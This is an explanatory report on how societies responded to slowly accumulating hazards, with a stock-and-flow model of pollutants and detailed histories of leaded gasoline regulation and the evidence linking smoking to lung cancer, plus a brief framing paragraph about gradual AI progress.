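# Slowly accumulating hazards: how societies responded to five of them, and what that suggests for gradual AI progress

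## What is a slowly accumulating hazard, and what counts as a timely response?

A slowly accumulating hazard, or slow hazard, is a harm that builds up through many small additions, none of which looks alarming by itself. Examples include lead from car exhaust, cigarette smoke, the air pollution that causes acid rain, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and the gases that warm the climate. A sudden hazard, such as an earthquake or a tornado, does its damage within minutes or days, and people can tell it has happened without scientific measurements. Societies tend to react quickly to sudden hazards and late to slow ones, and researchers who study environmental policy and crisis management have spent several decades trying to explain the difference.

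Glantz, in *Creeping environmental problems in the Aral Sea basin*, counts acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming as creeping environmental problems. His main case is the Aral Sea in Central Asia. In the early 1960s Soviet planners began diverting more water from its two rivers to grow cotton, and over the following decades the sea fell by about 15 metres and lost half its surface. It never looked much worse than it had the day before. Glantz considers this the common feature of such problems. Because today's change is small and tomorrow's will be about as small, neither officials nor residents find a reason to act differently. He also gives the example of mangroves cleared for shrimp ponds. One pond does not destroy a forest, but enough of them will, and it would be hard to identify the one that made the difference. The Environmental Law Institute makes the same point about deforestation,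 which runs at under 1 percent a year but still removes an area the size of Panama annually.

Glantz offers several reasons why nobody steps in. People regard what they have always done as harmless. Some of the science is nearly always uncertain, so anyone who prefers delay can find a paper to cite. And the people who decide often don't bear the harm. The officials in Moscow who approved the river diversions, for example, suffered nothing from the shrinking sea. Glantz calls such people "risk makers", to distinguish them from risk takers, who bear the risks they choose.

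He also quotes Al Gore's comparison with a frog that jumps out of boiling water but sits still in water that warms slowly. With slow hazards, somebody usually notices, often quite early, and much of the delay comes after that. The comparison puts the difficulty in the wrong place because the frog in the story never notices the warming.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) examines the delay after the first alarm from the perspective of crisis management. It sorts crises by how fast they begin and end, and calls those that do both slowly "creeping crises". It then tracks how much damage the threat could do and how much attention it gets, which need not change together. AIDS, one of the paper's examples, killed Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. A creeping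 crisis also produces smaller incidents along the way, which the paper calls precursor events. Officials who deal well with an incident can lose interest in what caused it, and the threat then keeps growing with less attention than before.

Boin and colleagues' working definition of a creeping crisis includes an insufficient response from authorities. This makes comparison difficult, because a hazard that governments handled promptly would never count as a creeping crisis, and one couldn't ask why some creeping crises meet a prompt response. It seems better to define a slow hazard by how the harm builds up and leave out the response.

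A hazard can count as slow whether it develops over months or centuries. Glantz's creeping problems range from famines, which take months, to global warming, which takes decades to centuries. Boin and colleagues include COVID-19, which went from a distant outbreak to a worldwide emergency in a few months. In all of these, each step was small enough to seem normal.

### Flow, stock and lifetime

The arithmetic of many slow hazards is that of a tank with an inlet and a leak. The flow is what people add each year, for example tonnes of a gas. The stock is what has accumulated and not yet decayed or left. If the leak takes away a constant fraction of the stock, then:

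change in stock per year = emissions per year − (stock ÷ lifetime)

The lifetime is the average time that a molecule stays in the air before something destroys it or washes it out.

Emissions can fall a long way while the hazard gets worse. Suppose people emit 10 units a year of a gas with a lifetime of 100 years, starting from zero. After 20 years the stock is about 181 units, and about 1.8 units leave the atmosphere each year. If a government then halves emissions to 5 units, a large cut by the standards of environmental policy, the stock still grows by a little over 3 units a year. Holding it level would take a cut of about 82 percent.

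If emissions stop altogether, the equation gives e^(−t ÷ lifetime) as the share of the stock that remains after t years. For a gas with a lifetime of 52 years, the share remaining after 20 years is e^(−0.385), or 68 percent.

| Lifetime | Left after 1 year | Left after 20 years | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | none | none | none | none |
| 52 years | 98% | 68% | 38% | 15% |
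| 100 years | 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |

A pollutant with a lifetime of five days is practically gone within a month of a ban. Its stock never amounts to more than about five days of emissions, so the air on any day reflects what people emitted that week. For the long-lived gases the air reflects what the previous two or three generations emitted. (Carbon dioxide does not fit a single lifetime, because oceans, plants and rocks take it up at very different speeds, but it belongs with the long-lived gases.)

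The chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation, show how a stock can persist after the flow into it has been cut. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to replace these chemicals, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers had put into aerosol sprays, foams, refrigerators and air conditioners. Almost four decades later, NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that the year's ozone hole over Antarctica was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurement, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The treaty made a difference, since the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals were still as abundant as at their peak in 2000. But chlorine from these compounds in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen only by about a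 third, according to the NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka in Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

Weather makes a slow trend harder to see. The 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, prolonged the loss of ozone. The amount of chlorine hardly changed between the two years. Judging the treaty by either year alone would have been a mistake, and people trying to decide early on whether a hazard exists face the same problem.

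### Latency

Harm can also be delayed even when nothing stays in the environment. This delay between exposure and harm is called latency. Smoke clears from a room within hours, but a disease it starts may take decades to appear.

Suppose an imaginary dust makes a fixed share of the people who breathe it ill exactly 20 years later, and exposure grows by 5 percent a year. Exposure today is then about 2.7 times what it was 20 years ago, but today's patients are ill from that earlier exposure. A health ministry that counts current cases therefore measures well under half of the harm that this year's exposure will cause. Even if a ban ended all exposure tomorrow, new cases would keep rising for 20 years, to about 2.7 times today's number, and in the meantime the ban would look like a failure to newspaper readers.

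Real mineral dusts behave somewhat like this. Liu, Bardsley and colleagues argue that risk managers should count cumulative effects. They describe how asbestos and silica gradually build up in the lungs and cause scarring and sometimes cancer, and how slowly limits on workplace exposure arrived even as the evidence grew. The dust in the body could be called a stock, but cleaning the air does not remove it, so the delay is the same. Latency also makes it harder to show what caused an illness, since a patient may have been exposed several jobs and addresses ago.

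### Measuring how late a response came

To compare hazards, we need dates. The warning date is the year of the first published evidence of harm that specialists took seriously. The response lag is the number of years from the warning date to the first binding rule that cut exposure or emissions. The phase-out lag is the number of years from the warning date until exposure or emissions had fallen by about 90 percent, if they ever did. People disagree about all three.

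The warning date is probably the hardest to determine. Suppose a chemist predicts a harm from laboratory work in 1950, a field study confirms it in 1962, and a law follows in 1965. The response lag is 15 years if the prediction counts as the warning and 3 years if only the confirmation does. Critics of the government will choose 1950 and its defenders 1962. Both choices are defensible, as Glantz's series of thresholds shows. People first become aware of a change, then see it as a problem, then as a crisis, then accept that someone must act, and finally act. Different groups cross these thresholds at different times, and a minority of scientists may dispute for years that anyone should have crossed them. Counting a warning only if specialists took the evidence seriously excludes a lone pamphlet that turned out to be right, but it still requires judgement about who the specialists were.

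Hindsight also makes it hard to judge whether a response was timely, because warnings that proved correct are easier to find afterwards than those that came to little, which people tend to forget. In the 1970s, researchers warned that deserts were spreading in the West African Sahel. Glantz reports that later estimates of the rate differed by a factor of ten and that some scientists doubted the deserts were growing at all. A government that acted on every early warning would act on some mistaken ones, and part of any response lag is time that people reasonably spent finding out whether the warning was right.

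The dispute about the response lag is over which rule counts. Glantz lists four possible aims of "action", which are to slow the change, arrest it, reverse it, or restore what was there before. A government that has slowed the change will therefore say that it has acted, even if its critics disagree. A warning label or a voluntary pledge does not meet the definition above, which requires a binding rule that cuts exposure or emissions. The definition leaves open whether a rule in one country counts as a response for the whole world, and whether a ban on one minor use is enough. The tank arithmetic is a reason for caution about early rules in particular, because a first rule that trims the flow of a long-lived gas can produce a short response lag while the stock keeps growing for decades.

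The phase-out lag depends on what one counts, though its 90 percent figure makes it look like the firmest of the three. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that this exempt use is now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. A country can therefore phase out a chemical as a product while its factories continue to leak it.

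Emissions are also often inferred, because nobody meters every leak. Scientists measure the stock in the air and run the tank equation backwards to estimate emissions, so the answer depends on the gas's lifetime. *Observationally-derived Fractional Release Factors, Ozone Depletion Potentials, and Stratospheric Lifetimes* (Tuffnell, Western and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the four long-lived CFCs it studied break down much sooner than scientists had believed. For one, CFC-13, the estimated lifetime dropped from about 630 years to 366. A gas that decays faster needs larger emissions to maintain the same abundance, so emissions must be higher than the older figure implied, by a factor of about 1.7 if the stock were steady.

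Even with agreed dates, a ten-year lag does not mean the same thing for every hazard. In the tank model, each tonne of a gas with a lifetime of 100 years adds 100 tonne-years of pollution over its whole stay, while each tonne of a pollutant with a lifetime of five days adds about 0.014. A ten-year delay in banning the short-lived pollutant causes ten more years of bad air, which ends within weeks of the ban. The same delay with the long-lived gas leaves a burden that lasts into the next century. So a response is timely if the cut comes while the harm already on its way is still small, and how many years that allows depends on the hazard's lifetime and latency. Nobody can measure future harm with much confidence, so lags in years remain the practical yardstick, to be read alongside each hazard's lifetime and latency.

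### Why these five hazards, and why AI

Leaded gasoline, tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change all built up gradually, and each has a long public record of warnings, rules and results. Governments responded at very different speeds, which makes the comparison useful, because a set of only failures could not show what a quick response requires. The five also differ in how long the hazard lasts, how long its harm takes to appear, who suffers, and how easily people could switch to something else.

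The choice of cases is open to objection. *Blindsided by Change* (Olson and Rejeski, 2017) argues that acid rain and ozone depletion emerged fairly rapidly and so were not slow threats. If so, their speed may help explain why governments acted on them. Any choice of cases also has a selection effect, because it leaves out slow hazards that nobody has noticed. Five famous cases can suggest which conditions matter, but they are too few to prove it.

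People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence because its capabilities have risen through many releases, most of them a modest step beyond the last. Some researchers argue that the danger is growing in the same gradual way. If they are right, a government that waits for one obviously alarming system may wait too long. Measuring a response lag for AI therefore requires first deciding what would count as the warning.

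## Why did leaded gasoline stay on sale for decades after the first warnings?

The first warnings about leaded gasoline came before it went on sale. In December 1921 chemists at General Motors, led by Thomas Midgley, discovered that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, would stop a gallon of gasoline from "knocking", the premature burning that wastes power and damages the engine. Over the following year scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT wrote to the company about the danger, and the US Public Health Service asked whether the fuel might be a "serious menace to public health". Midgley replied that the company had thought seriously about the problem but that nobody had yet collected any experimental data. Sales began in February 1923.

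General Motors had alternatives to lead. The historian Kovarik (2005) points out in *Ethyl* that Midgley's laboratory had found many substances that stopped engine knock, and that racing drivers already used ethyl alcohol. But a penny's worth of lead was enough to treat a gallon, and General Motors could profit from lead in a way it couldn't from alcohol, which any distiller could supply. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded gasoline could take 20 percent of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey (now Exxon) sold it through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation.

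### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In late October 1924, five workers died within a week after making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Some of the men there snatched at imaginary insects, and hospital staff put several in straitjackets. Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19 deaths, including earlier and later ones at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and the state of New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

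The companies answered that the workers had handled the concentrated liquid, while motorists were exposed to it only in a very dilute form. Midgley poured some of the liquid over his hands in front of reporters and said that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had sold the fuel for over a year with no report of ill effects. He was right that no driver would get a dose like the one at Bayway. But a year without such reports was weak evidence that the fuel was safe, because lead builds up in the body.

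Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had turned down an offer from General Motors to study tetraethyl lead, predicted in an April 1925 speech that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly every car would be running on leaded fuel by the time officials recognized the danger (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, called more than 100 people from industry and public health to Washington on 20 May 1925. Ethyl mainly argued that lead had no substitute. Kovarik calls this deceit, since Midgley's own laboratory had found several. The company suspended sales while a committee of experts examined about 250 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good reason to prohibit the fuel. It had worked for only about seven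 months. It cautioned that wider use and longer exposure might cause harm it couldn't yet detect, and asked for publicly funded research to continue. That research did not follow. Sales resumed, the local bans lapsed, and within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

### Kehoe's rule

The industry funded most of the research that did take place. The leading researcher was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from the companies that made and sold leaded gasoline. He held that the industry would control a hazard once somebody had demonstrated it, and that the use of lead should continue until then. This position became known as Kehoe's rule.

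Requiring proof of harm before acting is workable for a product whose harm appears quickly. Researchers could demonstrate harm from lead only in people who had already breathed it for years, so the proof would come after the damage. The rule also left critics to supply the proof while the companies paid for most of the studies. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the first federal health limits on lead in gasoline, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) that the industry could require scientists to get its approval before publishing. Until the early 1970s, they write, the great majority of relevant studies favoured the industry. Tobacco companies also paid for research that helped them cast doubt on the harm from smoking.

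Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including people who lived far from traffic, and volunteers who took in more lead also excreted more. He concluded that lead occurred naturally in the body, which kept it in balance, and that it did harm only above about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL).

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged this conclusion in 1965. He had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes. To get clean readings, he had to rid his laboratory of lead from air, dust and glassware, which made him doubt other researchers' baselines. Patterson argued that Kehoe had shown that lead was typical but not that it was natural. He estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. Later work supports the scale of his estimate. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level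 Environmental Exposures*, a blood lead level of 10 µg/dL is about 100 times the level scientists estimate for children before industry.

Patterson had evidence of exposure but couldn't show that it was making ordinary people ill. *Human Health Risks* dates the first convincing evidence of IQ deficits from fairly low exposure to 1979. A government that followed Kehoe's rule would therefore have had little evidence to act on until then, more than half a century after Henderson's speech.

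### Catalytic converters and the rule of 1973

In the early 1970s a regulator gained the power to restrict lead in gasoline, and carmakers gained a reason to want it removed. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The Act's exhaust standards also pushed carmakers towards the catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust by passing it over a metal surface. Lead ruins the converter, so in January 1973 the EPA required the sale of lead-free gasoline for the new cars. General Motors had helped to create the Ethyl Corporation but had sold its share in 1962, so by then it had little to lose.

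Without further action, lead would have left the roads gradually as old cars were scrapped. Bridbord and Hanson wanted a health rule as well, to speed this up and to guard against future engines that could meet the exhaust standards on leaded fuel. They also hoped the rule would set an example for countries that did not require converters. Both men were in their first jobs, and they say they got the assignment mainly because nobody else was available.

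The rule limiting lead in gasoline met heavy opposition. Industry witnesses said as many as 50 refineries might close, and in the end one small, old refinery did, supposedly because of the rule. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 gave opponents another argument, because making gasoline without lead takes more crude oil. Some public health scientists also resisted because they worried that a campaign against gasoline would draw money away from removing old lead paint, the main cause of severe poisoning in children.

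The EPA also had to change its argument. Its first proposal, in February 1972, aimed to keep lead in the air below a particular level. But the data linking lead in the air to lead in the blood were poor, partly because children also swallowed lead in the dust and soil near roads. The revised proposal claimed only that people's total exposure to lead was already too high and that gasoline added substantially to it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then got a court to order a decision within 30 days, and the EPA issued its rule at the end of 1973. Refiners had five years to reduce the average lead content of all gasoline to 0.5 grams a gallon, at a time when leaded gasoline could contain up to 4 grams.

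### What the court decided in *Ethyl*

Makers of lead additives sued, and a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rule aside in December 1974. All nine judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright opened the majority opinion by writing that people had only recently begun to appreciate such dangers. According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers in the case knew about the dispute of the 1920s.

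Ethyl argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright answered that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, as a hurricane endangers a town even if it then misses. Ethyl also argued that the harm must at least be probable. The majority rejected that too, because it thought danger depended on both the likelihood of a harm and its severity, so a small chance of something terrible could justify a rule as well as a larger chance of something milder. Another appeals court had recently applied similar reasoning to asbestos-like waste in Lake Superior, based on an unproven theory that drinking it caused cancer, and the EPA had firmer evidence on lead.

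The companies also wanted the agency to judge exhaust "in and of itself". Wright gave the example of a person with 30 µg/dL of lead in the blood from food and another 30 from air. Either amount alone would be tolerable, but 60 is a definite threat. If the agency had to judge each source separately, it could not regulate either, however sick people became. This part of the ruling perhaps matters most for slow hazards, because every contributor can say that its own share is harmless.

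Wright then explained why the agency could not wait for better evidence. The harm might take a lifetime to appear, and exhaust lead had been at its current level for only 15 to 20 years. Everyone breathed it, so scientists had no unexposed group for comparison. People also took in lead from many other sources, and nobody could ethically give volunteers doses large enough to get results sooner. The court therefore asked only whether the agency had a rational basis for its conclusion. It would accept trends, preliminary data and projections from incomplete evidence, but not "hunches or wild guesses".

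How far this reasoning applies depends on the wording of the law. Another section of the same Act covered pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which the majority read as requiring actual harm. If Congress had used that phrase in the fuel section, the companies would probably have won. In 1977 Congress instead amended the fuel section to cover emissions that officials may reasonably expect to endanger health.

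### Lead in gasoline and lead in blood

The best evidence came after the rule. A blood test measures lead from every source, but it mostly reflects recent exposure because lead leaves the blood within weeks or months. Some of that lead moves into bone, where it can stay for decades. Blood lead levels therefore fall soon after exposure does.

Between 1976 and 1980, the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II) covered 27,801 Americans, and government scientists measured lead in the blood of 9,933 of them, according to LEAD Action News, a campaign newsletter. The CDC, the federal public health agency, reported that the average fell 36.7 percent, from 15.8 to 10.0 µg/dL, with declines in both sexes and in every race and age group. The analysts ruled out laboratory error and changes in the regions, seasons or incomes sampled as explanations. The largest change they could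 find in the sources of lead was the decline of leaded gasoline.

Blood lead and the use of lead in gasoline could have fallen together by coincidence. The EPA's economists took up this objection when the agency considered a stricter limit. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, noted that blood lead also rose every summer, when people bought more gasoline, and then fell again. A slow improvement in paint or diet wouldn't produce that pattern. They applied the main tests for inferring cause, which epidemiologists had debated in the case of smoking, and concluded that gasoline accounted for about half the lead in American blood during the 1970s.

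An experiment in Turin addressed the possibility of coincidence more directly. Researchers arranged for the region's gasoline to contain lead from Broken Hill in Australia, which has a distinctive mix of isotopes, and looked for that mix in people's blood. LEAD Action News reports that about 30 percent of the lead in their blood came from gasoline, lower than the American estimate but still a large share for a source the industry had called negligible.

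### The cost-benefit study of 1985

The 1973 rule limited the average amount of lead across all gasoline, so refiners could put more lead into each leaded gallon as sales of unleaded grew. In 1982 the EPA closed this loophole by setting a limit of 1.10 grams per gallon for leaded gasoline alone. It also let refiners trade, so that one could put 1.20 grams into a gallon if another used only 1.00. Additive makers and oil companies tried to undo the limits in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group.

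Some drivers also put leaded gasoline, which was cheaper, into vehicles that needed unleaded. A 1983 survey found this in about 15.5 percent of those vehicles. It destroyed their catalytic converters and, in newer cars, raised hydrocarbon emissions by 500 percent and carbon monoxide emissions by 300 percent.

In August 1984 the EPA proposed to cut the limit from 1.10 grams to 0.10. To estimate the cost, Schwartz and colleagues ran a computer model of the country's refineries twice, once with each limit, and took the difference. Their estimates for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars, assume that the rule would end 80 percent of the misuse of leaded fuel:

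| Item | Estimate for 1986 |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Heart disease and high blood pressure in men | 5,897 |
| Less pollution other than lead | 222 |
| Lower car maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining cost | 608 |

The figure for children assumes an average benefit of $3,500 for each of about 172,000 children who would otherwise have had blood lead above 25 µg/dL. It is probably too low, because it leaves out any lasting damage to their health or intelligence. Three quarters of the total benefits come from new studies linking lead to blood pressure. The EPA did not rely on these studies in setting the limit because other scientists had not had time to examine them. Without the blood pressure benefits, the total is still about three times the cost.

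The estimated maintenance savings alone exceed the refining cost. Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, so drivers as a group would have gained from the rule even if lead had been harmless to people. They kept buying leaded gasoline because they saw the price at the pump and not the later repair bill. Retailers also marked up unleaded by three or four times the difference in manufacturing cost.

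The limit on lead fell to 0.50 grams a gallon in July 1985 and to 0.10 in January 1986. The EPA also moved to let refiners who cut early save their unused allowance for 1986 or 1987 or sell it, which Schwartz and colleagues expected to save about $200 million. The agency stopped short of zero because some older engines seemed to need a little lead, between 0.04 and 0.07 grams a gallon according to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986). Schwartz (1994) later argued that his study took cost out of the dispute and left the two sides arguing only about timing. He is defending his own work, but he makes a useful comparison with leaded paint, which the housing department had made little progress in removing from American homes.

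The response lag to the 1973 rule is 48 years if the warning was Henderson's 1925 speech, and eight years if it was Patterson's paper. Lead emissions had not fallen by about 90 percent until around 1986, some 61 years after the speech. The 1924 bans came within weeks of the Bayway deaths but did not last, so counting them as the response would make a slow case look quick.

### The end of leaded gasoline, and the lead that remains

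The US Congress banned the sale of leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of American children aged one to five with blood lead above 10 µg/dL fell by 98 percent between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Refiners replaced some of the lead with MTBE, which seeped into groundwater that cities used for drinking (McGarity 2019).

European countries had banned leaded gasoline by 2000. Many poorer countries were still using it, and the United Nations Environment Programme led a campaign from 2002 to help them switch. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Midgley's discovery. Small aircraft with piston engines still commonly burn leaded fuel.

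Many of the people harmed by leaded gasoline are still alive. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to it had lowered the IQ of Americans then living by a total of about 824 million points, a figure that *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* repeats. That averages 2 to 3 points each across roughly 320 million people, too little to notice in one person. The total comes from a model that has to estimate older people's exposure from records of gasoline use, because national surveys did not measure blood lead before the 1970s. The conversion to IQ depends on studies that must separate the effect of lead from that of poverty, so the rough size of the loss is more certain than the exact figure.

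American health officials have repeatedly lowered the blood lead level they treat as a concern. The CDC advised follow-up tests for children above 30 µg/dL in 1978 and above 25 by 1985, and its reference value has been 3.5 since 2021. The average American's level in 1976 was more than four times the current reference value. That value is set to mark the 2.5 percent of young children with the highest levels. Lower levels aren't necessarily safe, because scientists have found no safe level.

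Estimates of worldwide deaths from lead differ widely and lag by several years. The World Health Organization attributes more than 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead, mostly from heart disease and strokes. Two World Bank researchers estimated about 5.5 million for 2019. Much of the gap arises because they counted heart damage that lead causes other than by raising blood pressure. Both figures include lead from sources besides gasoline, such as old paint, battery recycling and cookware. But Sutton's *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* notes that residues of the fuel persist, and a ban on sales does not remove the lead already in the soil beside busy roads.

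## Why did smoking deaths keep rising after the link to cancer was shown?

Lead in people's blood fell within months after refiners took it out of gasoline, but lung cancer death rates kept rising long after cigarette sales began to fall. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and Americans went on smoking more. According to the medical website CancerNetwork, average consumption was 54 cigarettes per person in 1900, 4,345 in 1963 and 2,261 in 1998. The lung cancer death rate peaked around 1990 among American men and about a decade later among women, so men's death rate rose for roughly a quarter of a century after consumption turned down. The American Cancer Society's *Trends in cigarette consumption and lung cancer mortality rates by sex* explains this delay by the time the disease takes to develop. Other causes of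 lung cancer can't explain much of it, since HHS, the US health department, attributes 87 percent of the country's lung cancer deaths to smoking.

### The hospital study of 1950

Lung cancer was once rare, but recorded deaths from it in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis explained most of the rise, others blamed exhaust fumes or dust from tarred roads, and a few suspected tobacco. In Germany in 1939, Müller found 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer and 14 among 86 healthy men. The British pathologist Ernest Kennaway also pointed to cigarettes, but *Medicine and the Public* notes that his work had little influence because people did not yet accept statistical correlations as a proper kind of explanation.

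Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, used a case-control design, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who had a different illness, normally in the same hospital.

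Nearly every man in 1940s London had smoked, so the comparison between smokers and non-smokers relied on a small number of non-smokers. Of 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. The amounts smoked provided broader evidence. Among the smokers, 26 percent of the cancer patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 percent of the others. Doll and Hill estimated, on assumptions they called speculative, that above the age of 45 the risk rose in direct proportion to the amount smoked, and that at 25 or more cigarettes a day it was about 50 times a non-smoker's.

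The interviewers almost always knew who had cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill checked for this bias by looking at 209 other patients whom the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer, but whose diagnosis later turned out to be wrong. If the interviewers had been biased, these patients would also have been recorded as heavy smokers, but their recorded habits matched those of everyone else without the disease.

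Wynder and Graham published a large American study the same year with similar results. Of 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3 percent were non-smokers, against an estimated 14.6 percent of comparable hospital patients.

### Fifty years of British doctors

Case-control studies depend on sick people's memories. To avoid this, Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors in 1951 to ask about their smoking, then tracked their deaths by cause. Doctors were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. Doll, Peto and colleagues reported the results after half a century in *Mortality in relation to smoking* (2004). Of the 34,439 men who had answered, 25,346 were known to have died.

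If the continuing cigarette smokers had died of lung cancer at the same rates as people who had never smoked, there would have been 13.7 lung cancer deaths among them between the ages of 35 and 84. Instead, there were 218. Smokers also died more often of heart disease and many other conditions, so lung cancer accounted for less than half of their extra deaths. Among men born between 1900 and 1930, continuing smokers died about ten years younger than non-smokers, and smoking killed about half of the continuing smokers.

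The lag shows up in lung cancer death rates by age. Each year the disease killed about 0.6 of every 1,000 continuing smokers aged 45 to 54, 1.8 at 55 to 64, 6.2 at 65 to 74 and 8.7 at 75 to 84. The median smoker had started at 18, so he faced little danger from lung cancer for his first three decades of smoking and much more after that.

Early studies also understated the harm because most older smokers had grown up before cigarettes were common. In the 1950s, male smokers aged 70 to 89 died at a rate only 16 percent higher than non-smokers of that age. By the 1990s, smokers in that age group had smoked cigarettes since their youth, helped in many cases by the cheap ones Britain issued to conscripts, and they died at 2.8 times the non-smokers' rate. Doll and colleagues write that even in the 1980s scientists greatly underestimated the full effect, because no population had yet smoked heavily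 throughout adult life and been followed until death.

Giving up helped more quickly than the long delay might suggest. Men who stopped at 60 gained about three years of life compared with those who carried on, men who stopped at 50 gained six, and those who stopped at 30 avoided almost all the harm. The figures come from a study of male doctors in one country, and about a third of those asked never sent a usable reply. Smokers also drank more than non-smokers, but such differences are unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap in lung cancer.

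### Four stages of a cigarette epidemic

In 1994 López, Collishaw and Piha, who worked for the World Health Organization (WHO), based a general model on the experience of Britain, the United States and a few other countries. It divides a century into four stages of about 25 years each. The percentages below come from Reubi's summary in *Modernisation, smoking and chronic disease* (2016).

| Stage | Men who smoke | Women who smoke | Deaths from smoking | Policy |
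|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Rise to 15% | Very few | Not yet visible | Hardly any |
| II | Peak at 60% | Rise above 30% | Begin to rise among men | Weak |
| III | Fall to about 40% | Level off at 40%, then fall | Reach 30% of all deaths among men | Begins in earnest |
| IV | Keep falling | Keep falling | Fall slowly among men, reach 20% among women | Comprehensive |

In the model, deaths from smoking peak three to four decades after smoking does, so during stage III deaths climb while smoking falls. The public also comes to support strong measures in that stage, when the deaths are hard to ignore, but most of the people who will die from smoking over the next 20 years have already smoked for decades. Peto (1994), in *Smoking and death*, estimated that smoking was killing about two million people a year in developed countries, and that the number was still growing as women's death rates rose.

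In *Stages of the cigarette epidemic on entering its second century*, Thun, Peto and colleagues checked the model against deaths in 41 countries. It still described many rich countries reasonably well, though smoking had fallen more slowly than predicted. In poorer countries it seemed to fit men but could not predict whether women would take up smoking. Few women in China and India have. Reubi objects that the model ranks countries by development, with the West at the top, as if all must go through the same stages.

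### Is a statistical link a cause?

By the mid-1950s hardly anyone who had studied the figures denied that smokers got more lung cancer, but people still argued over whether smoking caused it. Researchers could not order people to smoke for 30 years, so they could not settle the question with a trial, as they would for a new drug. Doll and Hill had considered other explanations in 1950. The cancer could not have caused the habit, since people took up smoking long before they fell ill. Doll and Hill could also think of no common cause that would make a person smoke and then produce a tumour 20 to 50 years later.

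Ronald Fisher, who had done more than anyone to establish the randomised experiment, argued from 1957 that a person's genes might produce both a liking for cigarettes and a weakness for lung cancer. He cited data showing that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. He also stressed that lung cancer patients in Doll and Hill's study were slightly less likely than the other patients to say they inhaled (61.6 percent against 67.2). That difference had disappeared once Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with everyone they had interviewed. Fisher was a pipe smoker and a paid adviser to the tobacco manufacturers, but his objection was serious and needed an answer.

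The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered it in 1959. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. Let s be the share of smokers who carry the gene and n the share of non-smokers who do. Then:

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = (1 + s(k − 1)) ÷ (1 + n(k − 1))

If the gene is more common among smokers, this ratio grows with k but never exceeds s ÷ n, however dangerous the gene is. So for the gene to explain why smokers have ten times the risk, it must be at least ten times as common among them as among non-smokers. Even if every smoker carried it, no more than a tenth of non-smokers could. For heavy smokers, who have 50 times the risk, the limit is one non-smoker in 50. Fisher's twin data showed that genes have some influence on smoking, but not that smokers and non-smokers differ this much. He would also have had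 to explain why the gene suddenly began causing deaths in the 1920s.

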